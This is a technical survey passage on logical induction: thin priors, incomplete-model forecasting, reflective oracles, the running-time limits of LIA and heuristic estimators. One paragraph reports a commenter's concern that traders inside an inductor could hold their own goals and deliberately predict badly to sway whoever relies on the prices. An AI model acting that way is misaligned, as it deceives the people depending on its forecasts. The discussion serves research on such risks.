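Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem*, a post on "thin" logical priors, starts from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays the agent a larger sum if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the agent wants to be one that would pay. An agent that updates on seeing tails stops giving weight to the heads world and refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

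The coin could just as well be a distant digit of pi. Before the agent computes the digit, it has to give some weight to worlds where the digit is odd and some to worlds where it is even. Afterwards, it gives weight to only one of those groups, so it will want different things than it did before. To avoid this conflict, the agent needs a prior that keeps giving weight to both groups, however long one spends computing the prior.

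Benson-Tilsen calls such a prior thin. It must still include knowledge of what different policies would lead to, and the agent must be able to use the results of long computations by explicitly conditioning on them. A fixed, finite set of beliefs used to choose all later computations would also be stable, but Benson-Tilsen calls that a "small" prior. We could predict only that an agent with a small prior does whatever seemed best at one early moment.

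Benson-Tilsen shows that universal Garrabrant inductors are not thin, though they might seem suitable because they predict sequences of bits and never refer to logic. Early on, an inductor's probability for a distant binary digit of a number like pi will be around one half at best. Much later, given the same explicit information, the probability will be close to 0 or 1, because the traders have computed the digit in the meantime and their bets have moved the price. Nobody can then get a sensible answer about what the inductor would have believed if the digit had been different.

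A commenter under the post thought that this hidden learning also matters for ordinary prediction, because some traders might have their own goals and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. The guarantees rule this out in the limit, but the commenter would not trust an inductor's judgement at finite times, even after it had run long enough to learn every logical fact its users know.

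*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that receives logical facts explicitly, as proved sentences. While a sentence is undecided, its probability cannot fall below the chance that it is the next one sampled, and a similar upper limit keeps it away from 1. Choosing the order of the proofs therefore cannot push the probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and the beliefs converge. An agent could return to such a prior, but convergence alone does not show that the prior can be used to predict what different policies would lead to. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that a good thin prior may depend partly on subjective human judgements, in which case mathematics alone could not identify it.

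### Mathematics and observations together

The single market for mathematics and webcam images that Garrabrant and colleagues suggest could presumably also learn connections between the two. But their theorem about the universal semimeasure concerns only P_infinity, so it does not show that such a market would predict the webcam well on any given day. The theorem cannot be extended to the daily prices, because for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave probability at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every prediction, while the semimeasure's total loss on that sequence stays bounded. The set-up also fits a webcam poorly, because the deductive process is a program and a webcam may show things that no program could generate.

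*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) removes that second limitation. It replaces the prices of sentences with a forecaster's probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and lets the observations be random. Gamblers replace traders. Each bet pays its return on the actual sequence minus its expected return under the forecaster's distribution, so its expected payoff under that distribution is zero.

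The aim is to learn regularities in a world that is too complex to model completely. Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. The first bits may follow no pattern, or an adversary may choose them after seeing the forecasts. Kosoy calls the rule about second bits an incomplete model. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. For any countable collection of incomplete models, Kosoy proves that some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that is true. The proof assigns gamblers to each model, and their bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts violate it.

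This covers more than copying. For example, an incomplete model might require that each of three possible readings has at least a 10% probability, which fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. But Kosoy ignores computing time and forecasts sequences instead of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, so the result extends the part of the webcam idea about observations, but not the part about mathematics.

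Solomonoff's predictor can fail on the copying example. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, recounts a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which the predictor's forecasts determine the first bit of each pair. Although the copying rule never fails, the predictor's probability for the correct second bit stays clearly below 1 in infinitely many pairs. The predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it considers, so none of them can describe a world that depends on its forecasts.

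A reflective oracle closes this gap. It is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program consults the same oracle. When a definite answer would create a paradox, the oracle may answer at random, much as continuity lets a logical inductor avoid paradox over a sentence about its own price. With such an oracle, the best predictor is one of the hypotheses it considers.

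Kusum uses this to prove that the predictor learns the copying rule. One hypothesis in the class makes the predictor's own forecast for every first bit and follows the rule for every second bit. It can outperform the predictor only on second bits, and domination limits its total advantage, so the predictor's errors on those bits must approach zero. The theorem also covers rules that only require a probability to lie within an interval. If the rule's description length plus a constant is B bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than ε is at most B × ln 2 / (2ε²), however long the sequence is. For B = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 3,500 forecasts.

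The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it gives enough bits a probability of about 70%, about 70% of those bits turn out to be 1. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove this kind of convergence only when the market learns the answers soon enough, whereas Kusum's predictor sees each bit before it predicts the next.

Others have used similar constructions for agents that have to predict themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that there is a Solomonoff-style mixture over possible universes that can themselves query the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs an agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

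Reflective oracles deal with self-reference by removing most of the logical uncertainty. For example, to find out whether the digit of pi in position 10^100 is a 7, one could write a program that computes the digit and outputs 1 if it is, then ask the oracle a single question about the program's output. No computer can answer such questions on demand, because programs can at best approximate a reflective oracle in the limit, as they can P_infinity.

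## Can logical induction be made efficient enough to use?

LIA is computable, unlike P_infinity, but it is far too slow to use. Its total running time depends on how much work it does each day and on how many days pass before its prices are accurate.

### The cost of a single day

On day n, LIA's pool contains the first n traders on its list, and LIA has to find prices at which the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars. It tries possible lists of prices one at a time until one works. If the pool trades 30 sentences and prices are whole cents from 0 to 100, there are 101^30 possible lists, or about 10^60. Whole cents may soon be too coarse, because on day 20 the limit on the pool's gain is about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

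To test one list, LIA calculates the pool's gain under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences the pool trades. Thirty sentences have 2^30 assignments, or about 1.07 billion, and each extra sentence doubles the number. LIA makes similar checks to keep every copy of a trader within its budget. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the whole algorithm because it depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and candidate prices, and they don't specify that order.

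Ignoring the truth assignments and paying traders only when a proof appears would take less computation, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that such a market would only forecast whether a sentence is provable. If neither a sentence nor its negation has a proof, shares in both would end up worthless, and their prices would no longer need to sum to $1.

Better search methods could reduce this computation, but no logical inductor can be as fast as the traders it has to withstand. Suppose a program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time. A polynomial-time trader could then run that program to calculate today's price before placing its order. It could make the bets on "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" that the continuity rule exists to prevent, gaining at least 50 cents each time. The rule does not stop this trader, because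 the trader calculates the price in advance and then places a fixed order. If the trader waits for each bet to pay out before making the next, it never risks more than $1, so it exploits the market.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for markets in general. For any program that forecasts a trader's next move from its past moves, there is a computable trading rule that makes every forecast wrong. A market does not need such a forecast if it is given the trader's position before setting the next price. LIA has a similar advantage because it computes how the pool's orders depend on prices before choosing the prices, but this requires running every trader in the pool.

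The argument does not rule out a fast market if it only has to prevent exploitation by very fast traders. For example, a market that computes its prices in quadratic time might be able to prevent exploitation by traders that run in linear time.

### The number of days needed

Counting days is a poor way to compare inductors, because a day can contain any amount of computation. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives an example. If we keep only an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n), those prices form a logical inductor that withstands even exponential-time traders. This works because the day numbers grow so fast that a running time exponential in n is less than one polynomial in the original day number. The new inductor is stronger on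 each of its days, but its fifth day takes as much computation as day 4,294,967,296 of the old one.

In LIA itself, the weights on the traders limit how often prices can be badly wrong about a sentence that has already been proved. Suppose a trader waits for the proof of a particular sentence and then buys one share on every day when the price is 90 cents or less. (To keep its orders continuous, it buys smaller amounts at prices slightly above 90 cents.) It gains at least 10 cents on each of those days and never risks a loss. If it is the kth trader on LIA's list, its copies have a total weight of 2^(−k). The whole pool gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 between them, so this trader's weighted gains stay below $3. After the proof, the price is therefore 90 cents or less on fewer than 30 × 2^k days.

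If this trader came first on the list, the limit would be 60 days, and if it came twentieth, the limit would be about 31 million days. But LIA lists every program, so a trader whose program is only 20 bits long could have a million others ahead of it, and the number of days would then have more than 300,000 digits. LIA may do much better in practice, but this calculation doesn't guarantee that it will.

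It also limits only the number of bad days after the proof appears, not when they occur. For theorems in general, Garrabrant and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5.1 that no program can calculate when the bad days will end. This holds for every logical inductor whose theory can describe computations, however it is implemented.

The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives something impossible. Given any sentence and any small margin, the program would output a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1, provided the sentence is a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

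1. The first search looks for a proof of the sentence. If it finds one, the sentence is a theorem.
2. The second search tries smaller and smaller margins. For each margin, it looks for a day after the program's deadline when the price is still too low. If it finds one, the sentence is not a theorem.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds, and the second never does because the deadlines are correct. If it is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, because P_infinity gives positive probability to every sentence the theory cannot refute, including this one's negation. For a small enough margin, the price therefore stays too low forever, and the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. No program can do that for such a theory, so no program can output correct deadlines.

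The proposition rules out a single program that works for all theorems. It leaves open whether there are useful deadlines for narrower classes, such as claims about particular digits of pi. A program could decide all of those claims by direct calculation without contradicting the proposition. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how quickly they converge, and suggest that measuring it would give researchers further problems to work on. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that the theory still gave no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for various tasks, and no upper limits on what such a reasoner could do.

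### Choosing what to think about

The gap between 60 days and 31 million days suggests that LIA could be directed at a chosen question by reordering its list of traders. For Goldbach's conjecture, someone could put traders that specialise in prime numbers at the top. However, they would have to know which traders those are, and relevant patterns may come from distant parts of mathematics.

"Logical Induction" itself suggests letting a separate program allocate computing time with advice from a partly trained inductor. Suppose the inductor prices Goldbach's conjecture at 95 cents if a certain lemma is true and 85 cents if it is false, while a second lemma makes no difference to the price. The program would then work on the first lemma. This plan is weak because it relies on the inductor's early prices, which carry no guarantee. The program would also have to decide when to stop working on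 lemmas and train the inductor further, which is another decision about how to spend computing time.

A short forum comment, *variations of the garrabrant inductor*, proposes changing the inductor instead. The modified inductor would first run its traders on the chosen sentence, then on other sentences picked at random, favouring those whose prices most influence the chosen sentence's price. The commenter thought a speedup would be hard to prove and did not know whether the change would work in practice.

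A full solution would also need a way to decide when to stop computing. The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. If an agent will act the same way whether a sentence's probability is 80% or 99%, computing time spent narrowing that range is wasted.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If a version with limited computation doesn't find a proof in time, it has no estimate of how likely its opponent is to cooperate. A logical inductor would give it a probability, but this only helps if the inductor can produce a good one with the same amount of computation.

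### Old evidence and new theories

LIA's list of traders also determines how it treats old evidence. The kth trader joins the pool on day k, with a budget and weight that do not depend on how well it would have done before then. If general relativity were a trader, it would earn nothing for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit, because the market would already have priced in those observations when it joined. It could only earn money on later questions, such as how far the sun bends starlight. Physicists, by contrast, immediately counted Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory.

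Old evidence can still affect the prices indirectly. A trader may test a hundred formulas against a thousand known results, then bet on new cases using the formula that fits best. If the pattern continues, the trader makes money and the market prices come to reflect its predictions. Another trader may have grown rich by betting on theories that explain old anomalies, and its bets could raise the price of a new theory as soon as it is stated. This is the weak sense in which Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence.

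None of this explains how people come up with a theory like Einstein's. LIA finds theories only by brute force, and if a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, there are about 10^301 candidates of that length. Einstein evidently did not search that way, and understanding how people find good theories among so many bad ones would probably make a logical inductor faster.

### The proposed experiment

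Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but practical ensemble methods use the same basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones, and they often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will also lead to practical methods. The small-scale experiment they proposed, described earlier, would test whether a rough version of it works. Its traders would run in constant or linear time, and they suggest using gradient descent to approximate the prices.

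The traders could be very simple, because each needs to use only one pattern. In a domain of statements about divisibility, one might trade whenever the prices of a sentence and its negation don't sum to $1, and another might trade on the fact that every multiple of 4 is even. Neither has to predict which statements are true, and the market combines their corrections.

Gradient descent would replace the search through 10^60 price lists. It starts with any prices, measures how much the traders would buy or sell at those prices, and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce this amount. It can get stuck at prices where the traders would still trade but no small change reduces the amount. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that stable prices exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The experiment would also need a way to limit the traders' losses that takes less computation than LIA's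 method of checking truth assignments.

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small implementation of LIA that puts simplicity ahead of efficiency. At each update, the user supplies one observation and one trading algorithm, so the code does not have to list every possible trader. In the published example, the price after the first update is 1 for "the sky is blue" and 0 for "the sky is blue or the sky is green", which is impossible for probabilities. After the second update, these two prices are swapped, and the price of "if the sky is green, the world is round" is 0. The prices are now consistent, but they imply that the sky is green and the world is not round.

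Such results are not evidence against logical induction, whose guarantees do not cover the first two days, but they are not evidence that it can learn in practice either. LessWrong's index of posts on logical induction, which runs to September 2026, lists no title announcing results from the proposed experiment. This is weak evidence that nobody has run it, because a post may report the results without mentioning the experiment in its title, or the results could have appeared elsewhere.

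### Other work on the same problem

Researchers on prediction markets face a similar problem when they price many related bets at once. A market on which party will win each of fifty US states has 2^50 possible outcomes, or about 10^15. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) explains that keeping prices logically consistent is intractable for many markets of this kind. Approximate prices are easier to compute, but traders may exploit the errors and cause the market maker a large or even infinite loss. Still, Dudík and colleagues developed a tractable method for a large market in which people can trade almost any contract they can define.

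This work does not derive from logical induction, and the problem it solves is easier in one respect. The designer of an election market knows from the start which combinations of results are possible, whereas a logical inductor has to price sentences before anyone has proved how they are related.

*Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) also uses gradient descent, but to describe how a trader moves the market towards its own belief through a series of purchases. In the proposed experiment, the market maker would use gradient descent to find prices at which the traders stop trading.

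The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has taken a different approach to estimating what nobody has proved. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the idea of a heuristic estimator, which uses informal arguments to estimate a mathematical quantity and revises the estimate given new arguments. Its basic rule is to presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument shows otherwise.

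Twin primes are an example. About 7.2% of numbers near a million are prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, not a quarter of the time as they would be if they were independent, so the estimate doubles to 1.05%. Neither is a multiple of 3 a third of the time, compared with four ninths under independence, which lowers the estimate to 0.79%. Similar corrections for larger primes bring it to about 0.69%.

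The estimator takes the arguments as input, so it does not have to search for them. This avoids LIA's most wasteful step, but somebody else has to find them, and a dishonest or careless person could choose them badly. For example, anyone who stopped after the first correction above would overestimate the number of twin primes by about 50%. The main open problem for Christiano and colleagues is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. They describe one simple attempt that proved inadequate.

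A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. This requirement resembles the "no expected net update" theorem for logical inductors, but the research has a different origin. The paper names a 2012 work by Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise heuristic estimation. Tao used the presumption of independence to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory.

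One can also test an existing forecaster for arbitrage without building a market. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 70% to a conjecture and 55% to a weaker statement that follows from it. A trader could sell a share of the conjecture for 70 cents, buy a share of the weaker statement for 55 cents and keep the 15-cent difference. If the conjecture is true, the weaker statement is too, so the share the trader bought always covers the one it sold. This test applies the Dutch book argument at a single moment, so it is stricter than the logical induction criterion.

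The test works on open problems because it does not require knowing whether either statement is true. For the same reason, it cannot show that a model is accurate. A model that gave every sentence a probability of 50% would pass this test, and its probabilities for a sentence and its negation would always add up to 100%. Measuring calibration means comparing the model's probabilities with how often the statements turn out to be true, so it requires statements that somebody later proves or refutes. Those statements may be easier than the ones that stay open, so good calibration on them would not guarantee good calibration on the rest.
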